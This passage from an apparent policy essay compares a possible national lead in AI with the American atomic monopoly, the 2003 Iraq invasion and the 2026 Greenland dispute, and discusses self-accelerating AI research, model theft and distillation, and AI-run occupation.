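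Truman's government formally considered preventive war in April 1950, when officials from the State and Defense Departments reviewed American strategy. They doubted that an atomic attack would make the Soviet leaders surrender, expected the Soviet army to respond by overrunning much of Europe and Asia, and thought many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. In September Truman publicly rejected preventive war, and the Air Force suspended Orvil Anderson, the head of its Air War College, after he advocated it to a newspaper.

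### August 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. American intelligence had considered 1953 the most likely date. Spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had supplied detailed information, and the device closely followed the design of the bomb dropped on Nagasaki.

The United States kept its numerical lead after the monopoly ended, with 299 bombs in 1950 and 841 in 1952, while the Soviet Union had a handful and then a few dozen. But even a few atomic bombs can do terrible damage, so the Soviet arsenal changed what the Soviet Union could threaten long before it matched the American one. The American position from 1945 to 1949 fell well short of a decisive strategic advantage because the Soviet Union could still do serious harm, the United States depended on air bases in other countries, and the Soviet Union ended the monopoly within four years.

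### How far behind the Chinese models are

An AI lead is harder to date because it is a matter of degree and changes with every release. The research organisation Epoch AI found that from 2023 to about the end of 2025 every model at the frontier was American, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. Seven months is about a seventh as long as the atomic monopoly lasted.

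For much of 2026 the gap between American and Chinese AI seemed to be closing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gave the best Anthropic model a score of 1,503 in March and the best Alibaba model 1,449, on a ranking built from people's votes between pairs of anonymous answers. A 54-point difference means that voters prefer the stronger model's answer about 58 per cent of the time. Epoch AI calculated in May that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Many of the leading open models are Chinese. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence had measured a gap of 6 per cent in June, down from 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. By October *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned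 newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3 per cent.

On harder tests, however, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was well behind leading American models. In July, British and American government institutes tested its ability to carry out cyberattacks. It scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the leading American models (Shen 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The assessment, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), included a test of whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack.

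At the end of October, the independent tester Artificial Analysis rebuilt its widely used index, adding real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more private questions. The AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026) reports the results in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why have American models pulled ahead again?"). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, the best models from OpenAI and Google each scored 62, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and ranked twelfth. The same Kimi model had ranked fourth on the old version, so part of the apparent change came from the new test. 祁 nevertheless thinks the new test is better because it measures whether a model can work alone on long, difficult tasks. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warned in late November of a Chinese lag of up to nine months.

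These figures conflict less than they seem to. The best models all score near the top on easy tests, and people voting on everyday answers may not notice a difference that matters a lot in research or hacking. The harder tests are closer to the work in which a state would want a lead, so they deserve more weight here. But they compare only released models. American companies have stronger ones in-house, and Chinese companies might too, so the real gap could be larger or smaller than the public one.

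### Why an AI lead might feed on itself

The bombs in the American stockpile did not speed up the design of later bombs, whereas AI models help develop their successors. They run experiments, look for the causes of failed training runs and write the code that engineers use to train new models. The reasoning Amadori and colleagues describe, in which even a small lead keeps growing, depends on this feedback.

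The best evidence so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The details, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), are these:

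- On an index combining many benchmarks, scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
- Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times.
- Including models from all developers reduced the figure to 1.4.
- METR's guess was that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

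Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the models of July 2026 had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for automated research.

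One company's progress on tasks with clear answers is some way short of a runaway lead for a country, but simple arithmetic shows why people worry. Suppose a follower is seven months behind and keeps its old pace while the leader doubles its own. After a year, the leader has made two years of progress at the old rate and the follower one, so the follower needs 19 months to reach the leader's current level. If the follower's research also doubles in pace, but seven months after the leader's, when its models become good enough, it stays seven months behind. Those seven months then contain fourteen months of progress at the old rate.

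Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, extended the second possibility into a larger argument. He thinks that at several points in the industrial age, a country thirty years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. If AI made progress ten to a hundred times faster, a lead of between three years and about four months would give the same advantage. He put the chance that a single project would gain that ability at 30 per cent or more. The argument is weakest where it equates years of progress with military strength. Ships and aircraft from 1940 would certainly have easily defeated those of 1910, but a country would still have had to build them in large numbers, and manufacturing may not speed up as much as research.

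Computing power also limits the loop, because research needs computers as well as researchers. In a July note, METR staff guessed that researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive for research as a whole to go twice as fast (METR, 2026). This slows the leader down, but it may hurt the follower more. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* puts the United States' share of the world's capacity in large clusters of AI chips at about 75 per cent in May 2025, and China's at 15 per cent. If AI supplies the labour, the country with more chips can employ more of it. Segal thinks that if AI systems can improve themselves, middle powers such as Japan or India might never catch up.

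### Copying, theft and diffusion

Followers can catch up without matching the leader's research. One way is distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. In February 2026, 祁 writes, Anthropic reported that groups connected with DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It reported a larger operation in September. The Chinese companies have not confirmed all the details, and nobody outside them knows how much distillation helped. While it works, every improvement in the American models also gives the followers better answers to train on. OpenAI and Anthropic are now trying to stop it, so 祁 worries that less knowledge is flowing out just as the feedback inside the companies is getting stronger. He does not think anyone has shown that a permanent gap has formed.

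Theft could close the gap faster in AI than it did with the bomb. Soviet spies obtained a bomb design, but the Soviet Union still had to find uranium, build reactors and separate plutonium, and it did not test a bomb until four years after Hiroshima. A state that stole a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, would have the finished product. It could run the model as soon as it had enough chips, and use it to help with its own research. With a fifth of the leader's computing power, it would run fewer copies of the same model.

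Experts disagree about how well secrecy would hold. Hatz reports Ord's view that even with security as tight as the Manhattan Project's, key ideas would leak and rival teams would stay close behind. Kokotajlo replies that people leak and spy at a human pace. If research went ten times faster and leaks did not, a secret kept for four years would protect a lead worth far more than four years of progress at the old pace. He concedes that AI might make spying easier, and that Britain failed to keep its early industrial machinery from spreading abroad. Anthropic evidently thinks some information is worth protecting, since it had METR remove most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, on the ground that it could speed up other developers.

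AI capabilities also spread without spying. Companies publish papers, researchers change jobs, and anyone can study an open-weight model. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) compares three American frontier companies with a changing group of dozens of capable Chinese ones. Slowing one Chinese company would do little to slow the others, whereas the Soviet bomb came from a single state programme.

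It is less clear what catching up in AI would achieve. The Soviet Union ended the American monopoly with one working bomb, because even a crude bomb could destroy a city. A country that obtained last year's best AI model might likewise need only that model, if it were good enough to defend the country's networks and forces. But if the outcome depended on which side had the better model at the time, the country would have to steal or copy every new release.

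## The invasion of Iraq in 2003: no opposing coalition, but bases refused and a costly occupation

The American lead of 1945 rested on one weapon, the atomic bomb, and ended when the Soviet Union built its own. After the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, the United States had a much broader lead, and by 2003 it accounted for nearly half of the world's military spending. That March it invaded Iraq, a country of about 25 million people, over the objections of France, Germany, Russia and China and without the authority of the United Nations Security Council. Its troops took Baghdad in three weeks. Any constraints the United States still faced then must be fairly robust to a large lead, though perhaps not to one in AI.

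### Why no coalition formed

Kenneth Waltz, who argued that hegemony leads to balance, expected other states to start offsetting American power soon after the Cold War. In 1993 he thought Germany and Japan would probably become great powers again, with nuclear weapons. In 2000 he still expected a new balance but admitted that his theory could not predict when it would come. Germany and Japan remained under American protection, and in 2003 no government joined the war on Iraq's side. Waltz's forecast was hard to refute because it had no date, but after twelve years without any military alliance against the United States, other scholars had begun to look for reasons why none had formed.

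William Wohlforth argued in 1999 that the American lead was too big for other states to balance against, and he and Stephen Brooks developed the point in *World Out of Balance* (2008). In their view, balancing can hold back a state that is trying to become dominant, but stops working once the state has succeeded. A challenger would have to spend heavily for decades before it came close to the leader, and its partners would be tempted to let it bear the expense. It would also frighten its neighbours long before it frightened the United States. If China armed, for example, Japan and India would turn to the United States, which lies across an ocean and has no claims on their territory.

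Nuno Monteiro gave a different reason in *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (2014). A state with a secure nuclear arsenal does not need allies to survive, so Russia and China did not have to fear that they would be next when the United States invaded Iraq. He still expected wars, because small states on bad terms with the leading power lose the great power that might have protected them. Iraq had signed a friendship treaty with the Soviet Union in 1972 and bought most of its weapons there, but by 2003 it had no such protector. Monteiro calculated that the two decades after the Cold War made up less than a tenth of American history but more than a quarter of the country's time at war.

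Keir Lieber and Gerard Alexander argued in 2005 that most governments did not feel threatened by the United States and so had little reason to pay for a military build-up against it. In their view, American policy after the attacks of September 2001 was aimed at terrorists and a few hostile regimes.

The invasion of Iraq cannot show which explanation is right, because three conditions held at once: the United States was far ahead, the other major powers had nuclear weapons, and few states expected an American attack. Waltz's defenders can point out that China has since armed on a large scale and moved closer to Russia. But China has also driven Japan, India and Australia closer to the United States, much as Wohlforth expected.

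The explanations have different implications for AI. If Brooks and Wohlforth are right, a bigger lead makes a coalition less likely, so governments that want one must form it before the leader is far ahead. If Monteiro is right, Russia and China stayed passive because they were safe, so an AI lead that threatened their nuclear arsenals would give them a strong motive to form a coalition, though possibly too late. On Lieber and Alexander's view, whether a coalition formed would depend largely on whom the leader seemed likely to use its AI against.

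### Diplomatic obstruction

Some scholars, including Robert Pape and T. V. Paul in 2005, argued that states had resisted after all, by milder means that they called soft balancing. Pape meant the use of non-military tools, such as international institutions, trade and denial of access to territory, to delay or frustrate aggressive American policy. In early 2003 France, Germany and Russia opposed a second Security Council resolution, which would have authorised force, and the French president said France would vote against it whatever the circumstances. The United States, Britain and Spain withdrew their draft on 17 March. Three days later American and British forces invaded, with small contingents from Australia and Poland but none from Spain.

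The obstruction did not prevent the war but probably made it more expensive for the United States. In the Gulf War of 1991, which the Security Council authorised, other countries paid about $54 billion of the $61 billion cost. In 2003 the United States paid nearly the whole cost itself.

Brooks and Wohlforth replied that governments had ordinary reasons for acting as they did. Gerhard Schröder, the German chancellor, had just won an election in which he opposed the war, and Russia had commercial interests in Iraq. If every disagreement with Washington counts as balancing, they argued, the term explains nothing. Brooks and Wohlforth are probably right about motives, but a state can check the hegemon without wishing to contain it. Turkey refused the use of its territory mostly because of domestic politics, and this harmed the invasion plan more than anything France did in the Security Council.

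### Turkey's vote

The Pentagon planned to send most of its invasion troops into Iraq from Kuwait in the south, while the 4th Infantry Division crossed Turkey to attack from the north. The United States offered Turkey about $6 billion in grants, which could have backed much larger loans. On 1 March 2003 the Turkish parliament voted 264 to 250 in favour of admitting up to 62,000 American troops, with 19 abstentions. The motion still failed by three votes, because the constitution required a majority of the 533 members present. About a hundred members of the governing party had not supported it. Polls showed that some nine in ten Turks opposed the war, and many feared that it would lead to a Kurdish state on their border.

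Dozens of ships carrying the division's equipment were already waiting in the eastern Mediterranean. They had to sail through the Suez Canal and around Arabia to Kuwait, and the division entered Iraq only after Baghdad had fallen. About a thousand paratroopers dropped into northern Iraq in its place on 26 March to join special forces and Kurdish fighters. Donald Rumsfeld, the Secretary of Defense, said two years later that a proper northern attack would have captured or killed more of Saddam Hussein's men and weakened the insurgency, though he had an obvious interest in blaming Turkey. Tommy Franks, the American commander, used the waiting ships to help persuade Iraq to keep divisions in the north.

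Turkey lost the aid package, though it later opened its airspace and stayed in NATO. Its refusal changed the war but did not stop it, because Kuwait, which Iraq had invaded in 1990, was willing to host the main force. If Kuwait had also refused, the United States would have had great difficulty getting an army into Iraq. Refusing bases therefore has the same weakness as an alliance, since one willing neighbour can undo the effect of several unwilling ones.

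### Refusals in the Iran war of 2026

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran in early 2026, Spain refused to let American forces use Rota and Morón, two bases in southern Spain that it operates jointly with the United States. Its foreign minister ruled out their use for any strikes not covered by the UN Charter (Fortune, 2026). The United States moved 15 aircraft, including refuelling tankers, out of the bases, according to CTV News, and President Trump said he would cut off all trade with Spain. At the end of March, Spain also closed its airspace to American flights taking part in the war (El Día, *España cierra su espacio aéreo a aviones de EE.UU*, 2026).

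Trade continued normally after the threat until 8 July, when Trump again ordered a halt, this time at a NATO summit. Chronicle.lu's *Trump Orders Halt to US Trade With Spain Over NATO Spending, Iran* (2026), a Reuters report, says officials were then to list Spanish products that might be embargoed. The bases were not the only reason for the order, since Spain had also refused to commit to NATO's new spending target. An embargo on Spain alone would have been awkward because the European Union negotiates trade as a bloc, and Euronews' *How cutting trade ties between Spain and the US would hit* (2026) notes that it would have hurt both countries. In October American shipping regulators proposed a fee of $200,000 per voyage on Spanish-flagged ships, but this was over a separate complaint, under investigation since 2024, that Spain had turned American ships away from its ports (MarineLink's *FMC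 Proposes Remedies to Counteract Unfavorable Spanish Shipping Conditions* (2026)).

Saudi Arabia got a quicker result. On 3 May Trump announced Project Freedom, an operation to get merchant ships through the Strait of Hormuz, the exit from the Persian Gulf. The announcement surprised and angered the Saudi leadership, which refused to let American aircraft use Prince Sultan Air Base or Saudi airspace for the operation. Trump halted it after about 36 hours. New Lines Magazine noted that only two ships had passed through the strait by then, though he had promised hundreds.

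Two American officials told NBC News that the refusal forced the halt, according to bne IntelliNews' *Saudi Arabia denied US access to bases* (2026). The administration cited progress in talks with Iran, according to RANE (2026), and both reasons may have counted. Two Saudi sources confirmed the refusal to AFP but said that it applied only to Project Freedom (News Central's *Saudi Arabia Bars US Forces from Airspace, Bases*). Kuwait had imposed restrictions too. Both countries lifted them within days, Nukta reported, and American officials hoped to restart the operation. Saudi officials explained the refusal by saying that senior Americans had been playing down Iranian attacks in the region. It seems to have been meant to make Washington take Saudi security more seriously, and Riyadh lost far less by it than Spain stood to lose.

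Britain first refused Trump's request to use its bases, then on 1 March allowed their use for what the prime minister called a "specific and limited defensive purpose", destroying Iranian missiles at source. By 20 March, according to the House of Commons Library's *Lebanon and the end of UN Interim Force in Lebanon’s mandate*, the permission also covered missile sites that Iran was using to attack ships. Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026) doubted that anyone could maintain such a distinction during a war. A host country has limited control over how its bases are used if it cannot see what each aircraft does after takeoff.

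Refusing the use of a base is also a check only as long as the hegemon asks permission. Trump said of Rota and Morón, as UNB reported, "We could just fly in and use it". He was probably right that Spain would not have fired on American aircraft. But using a NATO member's base without its consent would have alarmed every other country that hosts American forces, and the United States needs many of those countries. Spain's refusal therefore had force partly because Washington wanted the consent of other hosts.

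### Could long-range weapons make bases unnecessary?

The United States can already carry out a single raid almost without foreign bases. In June 2025 seven American B-2 bombers flew from Missouri to attack Iran's nuclear sites and returned without landing, a trip of about 37 hours. Britain knew of the attack in advance but received no request to use Diego Garcia, its island base in the Indian Ocean, according to The War Zone's *U.K. Denying U.S. Use Of Key Bases Would Impact Bombers’ Role*.

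In a long campaign, however, losing Diego Garcia would roughly halve the number of attacks each bomber could make. The island is roughly 3,200 miles from those sites, so a bomber based there could make the round trip in about 13 hours. With twelve hours on the ground between flights, it could attack about once every 25 hours, compared with once every 49 from Missouri. The longer flight from Missouri also needs more tankers, which need bases too.

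AI would remove some of these limits. Aircraft without crews do not get tired, and they can be smaller and cheaper because they don't have to protect a pilot. A leading state with automated factories might build so many that it could accept each one attacking half as often. Uncrewed ships could launch them from the high seas without any other state's permission. But an aircraft that flies itself burns as much fuel as one with a pilot, and the cheapest drones have short ranges and carry little. AI might help design better engines or batteries, but aircraft based in Missouri would still have to fly the same distance to reach Iran.

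How much a leader would still need bases depends on what it wants to do. It would need them least to destroy a known target from far away. Protecting slow merchant ships, as in Project Freedom, takes aircraft overhead for hours every day. Occupying a country requires a land border, a port or an airfield through which to send fuel, vehicles and spare parts, whether people or machines do the fighting. Weaker states would thus lose much of their power to hinder raids by refusing bases before they lost their power to hinder an occupation, and the power they kept would do little for a government that mainly fears a raid.

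### A quick victory and a long occupation

American forces entered Iraq on 20 March 2003 and took Baghdad on 9 April. They left in December 2011, almost nine years later. Before the war, Rumsfeld had suggested it would cost under $50 billion. The Congressional Research Service later counted about $815 billion of war spending, and the Costs of War project at Brown University put the total above $2 trillion, including future care for veterans. Nearly 4,500 American service members died. Iraq Body Count, which compiles reported deaths, had recorded more than 110,000 violent deaths of civilians by the time the Americans left. A household survey published in 2013 estimated nearly half a million excess deaths, with a very wide margin of error.

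The occupiers had too few soldiers and too few Arabic speakers. A common rule among military planners calls for about 20 soldiers or police for every thousand inhabitants, which is half a million for Iraq. American troop numbers peaked at around 170,000. In 2006 a panel of senior American politicians and officials found that only six of the roughly one thousand staff at the embassy in Baghdad spoke fluent Arabic. Soldiers who could not talk to Iraqis had difficulty telling insurgents from civilians.

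The United States also dismissed the Iraqis who could have helped. In May 2003 its administrator in Baghdad, Paul Bremer, barred senior members of Saddam's party from public jobs and dissolved an army of nearly 400,000. Many of those men were armed and now had no salary. Violence fell sharply only in 2007 and 2008, when more American troops arrived and Sunni tribes that had been fighting them changed sides. The Americans put about 100,000 local men on the payroll, many of them former insurgents. Historians disagree about how much of the decline came from the extra troops, the tribes, or militias having already driven Sunnis and Shias into separate neighbourhoods.

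Occupiers normally rely on local people. The historian Ronald Robinson argued in 1972 that European empires depended on local collaborators and ended when the rulers ran out of them. Around 1900, about a thousand senior British officials administered some 300 million people in India, and Indians did nearly all the work beneath them. This gave collaborators some leverage, because they could do the job badly, demand something in return or leave.

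Iraqi leaders used that leverage. A 2008 agreement with their government required American troops to leave by the end of 2011. When the United States later wanted to keep a few thousand there, Iraqi politicians would not grant them immunity from Iraqi courts, and the troops went home. The Iraqi government owed its existence to the invasion, yet it was able to make the Americans leave. The Obama administration was not very eager to stay, which made this easier, but it did not try to overrule the Iraqis.

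### Weisiger's argument

Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks AI would leave much of this unchanged. He argues this in an essay on what artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking, would do for the first country to have it (Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*). He does not say whether AGI is near.

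Much of Weisiger's essay is about battle, where opponents learn to be unpredictable, so even a perfect strategist would lose some of the time. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 looks brilliant now, but the attackers could have been cut off in the Ardennes if the French and British had reacted faster. AGI might have chosen the same plan, but it would still have been a gamble. AGI would help more by making decisions faster, for instance in directing swarms of drones, but in Ukraine both sides have answered drones with jamming and netting. Weisiger expects machines to be destroyed quickly at the front, so an army would be limited by how fast it could replace them. He expects AGI to give a real advantage against an already modern army, but not a transformative one.

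Then he supposes that the leader wins anyway. He points out that the United States failed to install its preferred governments in Iraq and Afghanistan despite having enough military power. No AI-written message, however good, would persuade soldiers or citizens to act against their core interests. People who suspected that a friendly message was machine-made propaganda would probably trust the occupier less, and nationalist resistance would harden. He adds that nuclear powers have often struggled against countries without nuclear weapons, so even a state with a nuclear monopoly might not win ordinary disputes.

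Weisiger extrapolated from the AI of 2025, which solved hard problems but failed at simple ones, and he expected a military AGI to have similar blind spots that an enemy could exploit. Models have improved a great deal since, so this part of the essay is dated. But his point about political control does not depend on such failures, because the occupiers of Iraq were also intelligent and still struggled to control the country.

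### Machines as police and officials

The best reply to Weisiger is that the occupation of Iraq was costly because the United States lacked a particular kind of capacity. It had far more firepower than it could use, but too few soldiers on the streets, interpreters and people who knew the neighbourhoods. AI could make up for some of these shortages. Translation is already cheap. Cameras, telephone records and facial recognition software could identify many insurgents whom a foreign patrol would walk past. Roadside bombs killed about half of the Americans who died in Iraq, and uncrewed vehicles could have made many of the journeys on which they were killed. An occupier that lost machines instead of soldiers would face less pressure at home to leave.

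AI could likewise have done only part of the work of administration. It could have paid salaries, kept land records, answered complaints in good Arabic and audited ministries for theft, all of which the occupation did badly. It could not have repaired power lines, which insurgents attacked repeatedly, without engineers or robots to do the physical work. At the planners' ratio, an occupier would need half a million capable robots for Iraq, or fewer if each could work around the clock.

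The population's obedience is harder to replace. Iraqis objected to foreign rule as well as to bad government, so governing better would not have removed all their objections. But an occupier does not always need people's approval. Peter Liberman's *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) found that ruthless conquerors, such as Nazi Germany in Western Europe and the Soviet Union in Eastern Europe, had extracted a great deal from modern industrial societies. Both relied on local officials and police, so these cases do not show that an occupier could manage without them, but they do show that resistance often stays small when punishment is likely and severe. The United States used some brutality in Iraq, but its laws, press and voters limited how far it could go, and some soldiers reported abuses by others, which machines would not do unless their owners wanted them to.

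AI therefore threatens this check partly by making more depend on the occupier's own restraint. If a leader could run a country without its people's work, the people would gain little by withholding it. The tribes of 2007 could change sides for a price because the Americans needed them, and the politicians of 2011 could refuse terms because American troops could not easily have stayed without their agreement. A population that machines watched and policed would have much less to bargain with. No state has tried to run a conquered country this way, so this is speculation, and opponents would also have AI with which to hide, forge records and attack the system.

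Weisiger's argument also assumes that the leader wants to choose how other countries are governed. The leader might want only to stop them from building a rival AI, or to make them accept its terms of trade. That is a much smaller task than turning Iraq into a stable democracy. Iraq was under this more limited kind of control before 2003. From 1991 American and British aircraft patrolled large parts of its airspace, while sanctions limited its imports and UN inspectors dismantled most of its programmes for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Saddam Hussein continued to rule brutally, but he never rebuilt those programmes. These measures had achieved their main aim without an occupation, and the United States invaded partly because its officials did not know that.

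## The Greenland dispute of 2026: a hegemon that still needs its allies' markets and cooperation

Unlike Iraq in 2003, Denmark in 2026 had many powerful allies, but the strongest of them was the country threatening it. In January President Trump demanded that Denmark give up Greenland, an Arctic island of about 56,000 people that runs most of its own affairs while Denmark handles defence and foreign policy. Denmark could hardly have held the island against a determined American attack and could not have won a trade war with the United States on its own. Yet Trump withdrew his tariff threat four days after making it.

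### Four days in January

Trump had tried to buy Greenland in his first term, and from late 2024 he refused to rule out taking it by force. He said the United States needed the island for its security and did not want Russia or China as a neighbour there. On 14 January 2026 Denmark began sending reinforcements, and small contingents from France, Germany, Sweden, Norway and other allies joined them.

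On 17 January Trump threatened tariffs on Denmark, Norway, Sweden, Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. The tariffs would start at 10 per cent on 1 February, rise to 25 per cent by June, and stay until these countries supported an American acquisition of Greenland (Brezar, 2026, *Trump suspends European tariffs after 'framework' Greenland deal agreed*).

European governments considered retaliating with tariffs on 93 billion euros' worth of American goods, which the EU had approved during the trade quarrel of 2025 but never applied, according to Seton Hall University. President Macron of France also wanted to activate the anti-coercion instrument, a law the EU had never used, which lets it restrict the trade, investment and public contracts of a country that puts economic pressure on EU members. On 21 January the European Parliament suspended its approval of the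 EU's July 2025 trade agreement with the United States.

American markets were closed for a public holiday on Monday 19 January, so American investors could first respond on the 20th. That day Trump said there was "no going back" on Greenland. Towfighi reports in *Dow tumbles more than 850 points and dollar slides over Greenland* that the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell 2.06 per cent and the technology-heavy Nasdaq fell 2.39 per cent, their worst day since October. The dollar fell 0.8 per cent against a group of major currencies, and American government bonds fell as well. Investors usually buy dollars and American bonds for safety during a scare, so it was unusual for them to sell both.

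On 21 January, in a speech to the World Economic Forum in Davos, Trump ruled out force but demanded immediate negotiations. A few hours later he met Mark Rutte, the secretary-general of NATO, announced "the framework of a future deal" and dropped the tariffs. EU leaders held an emergency summit the next day anyway. They used it to prepare for another round of pressure, according to *EU to stay 'cordial' with US after Trump's Greenland threats* (Parrock, 2026).

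### Why Trump withdrew the threat

The market explanation fits the dates best. Brookings' *What follows President Trump’s decision to step back from threatening to use* (2026), published two days later, recalls that Trump had also retreated in the spring of 2025, when shares fell after he announced steep tariffs on most of the world. But on 20 January investors were also worried about a jump in Japanese government bond yields, which was pushing American bond prices down.

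Investors were also partly forecasting what Europe would do. Semafor's *Stocks tumble on uncertainty over Trump's Greenland threats* quotes a Wall Street Journal commentator who argued that a country will put up with a lot of economic misery before it gives up territory, and Goldman Sachs analysts were worried about European retaliation. Investors would have had much less reason to sell if they had all expected Denmark to give in by the end of the week. So allied resistance partly caused the fall in the market, and the two explanations overlap.

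The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that many officials in Brussels concluded that pushing back works. They had an interest in thinking so, but they also had some evidence. According to DW (2026), Trump scrapped the tariffs only hours after the EU moved to suspend the trade agreement. ORF America's *Trump's Greenland Reversal* puts the eight countries' trade with the United States at more than $700 billion a year. However, Europe had not yet imposed any tariffs, and it's uncertain whether 27 governments would have agreed to use the anti-coercion instrument.

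An earlier deal between Denmark and the United States suggests how much allies matter. During the First World War, the American Secretary of State, Robert Lansing, wanted Denmark's Caribbean islands and, as Brookings recounts, pressured the Danes by threatening to occupy the islands. Denmark sold them, and in 1917 the United States paid $25 million in gold for what are now the US Virgin Islands. Denmark was neutral then, with no alliance to call on and no common market to retaliate on its behalf. It was no stronger relative to the United States in 2026 than in 1916, but it did not sell Greenland. The comparison is only suggestive, because much else had changed by 2026, including people's views about selling inhabited islands.

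Most Americans opposed an invasion too, with 73 per cent against and 8 per cent in favour in a YouGov poll. Members of Congress from both parties travelled to Copenhagen to show support for Denmark, and European Pravda's *Why Trump backed down on Greenland and what he gets in return* (2026) adds that a quarrel with NATO allies could have hurt the Republicans in the November elections. Trump's own aides reportedly argued against an invasion. They had good reason to, because American officers would have had to plan to kill soldiers from their own alliance. Danish soldiers had standing orders from 1952 to fight back at once if attacked, and the Danish broadcaster DR later reported that the troops sent in January had brought explosives to wreck the main runways and blood for the wounded.

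Domestic opposition therefore explains Trump's promise not to use force fairly well, but it is a weaker explanation for why he dropped the tariff threat, since he had often imposed tariffs that voters and many Republicans disliked.

Trump seems to have wanted to own Greenland and failed, rather than asking for the whole island as an opening bid for a security deal. If he wanted only bases, he could probably have had them by asking. A 1951 agreement already gave the United States what Brookings calls "essentially carte blanche" for its forces there, and it had chosen to cut its presence from about 10,000 people to about 150. A reporter quoted in Vibe 107.6's *The reality behind Trump's Greenland deal* asked a diplomat close to the talks whether the framework was merely a way out for Trump, with no actual deal behind it yet. "Exactly," the diplomat said. In July, at a NATO summit in Ankara,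 Trump said again that the United States should control Greenland.

The pressures all peaked within two days, so nobody outside the White House can measure how much each contributed. Most plausibly, the prospect of war with an ally turned nearly everyone around Trump against using force, and the expected cost of a trade war, which investors made visible on 20 January, ended the tariff threat. Talk of a framework let him present the retreat as a success.

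### What Washington got in September

After months of quiet negotiation, Trump and the prime ministers of Denmark and Greenland signed an agreement in New York on 22 September. ABC News' *What to know about the agreement signed by President Trump* (2026) sets out the main terms. The United States may expand Pituffik, its existing base in the north-west, and set up "defense areas" at Narsarsuaq in the south and Mestersvig in the east. No state outside NATO may build a military installation in Greenland or keep forces there. The three governments reaffirmed Danish sovereignty and the Greenlanders' right to self-determination. The agreement has no end date. If Greenland becomes independent, it is to stay in NATO and take over Denmark's obligations.

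Trump described this as "permanent control over security", according to CBS News' *Denmark and Greenland leaders cautiously optimistic after security deal with U.S* (2026). Danish and Greenlandic officials insisted that they had given up no sovereignty. The text allows both readings. Under the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Agreement Between the Government of the Kingdom of Denmark*, the United States "may establish additional defense areas", and the parties are to settle the "implementation details" by mutual agreement. If they cannot, the matter goes to deputy ministers after 90 days and then to ministers. The clause has no procedure for breaking a deadlock between ministers, and one could argue that only the details can be refused. Washington also gained a say over sensitive foreign investments, according to Political Wire's *Trump’s Greenland Deal to Take Effect* (2026).

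Greenland's parliament approved the agreement in early November with no votes against. ABC News' *Danish lawmakers approve a security deal with Greenland and the US* (2026) reports that the Danish parliament followed on 19 November, by 109 votes to none. The only step left before the agreement could take effect was a formality, a diplomatic note to the United States.

Denmark thus kept the island, but it still faced interference on Pettit's definition, which counts a credible threat even if nobody carries it out. Greenland's future governments will also find it harder to choose their own partners, because the agreement binds them even after independence.

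Trump threatened Greenland because he thought America needed its position between North America and Russia. Greenland was protected because America also needed European customers, European investors and a working NATO, which it could not simply seize.

### China's rare earths

Nine months earlier, China had put a different kind of pressure on Trump by restricting exports of rare earths, a group of seventeen metals. Manufacturers use several of them in the strong magnets inside electric motors, aircraft and missiles, and China refines about 90 per cent of the world's supply. On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced his worldwide tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of the metals and for magnets made with them. Later that month, American tariffs on most Chinese goods reached 145 per cent.

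Magnets soon ran short, and in May Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week. That month the two governments cut most of the new tariffs. In June the United States agreed to lift restrictions on selling China chip-design software and ethane, and China agreed to issue licences faster. In October China announced much broader controls, Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff, and the S&P 500 lost 2.7 per cent in a day. On 30 October Trump and Xi Jinping, the Chinese leader, met in South Korea. China suspended its October controls for a year. The United States cut one of its tariffs from 20 to 10 per cent and suspended, also for a year, a rule that extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies. The truce also included Chinese concessions, such as purchases of American soybeans.

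The United States imported only about $170 million of rare-earth metals and compounds in 2024, compared with its $700 billion of trade with the eight European countries. China's leverage in rare earths came from how long its customers would need to find another supplier. Its government could also act alone, whereas the EU needed its members' support.

This kind of leverage weakens with use, because customers start looking for other suppliers. In July 2025 the American defence department bought a stake in MP Materials, a mining company, to help pay for a magnet factory due to open in 2028. AI might shorten such delays by finding magnet materials that need no rare earths, or by running refineries with fewer experienced chemists, though someone would still have to build the refineries. AI also creates a new source of leverage, since a leading state can deny others access to its models, as the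 American order of June 2026 did.

### Growth that speeds up with size

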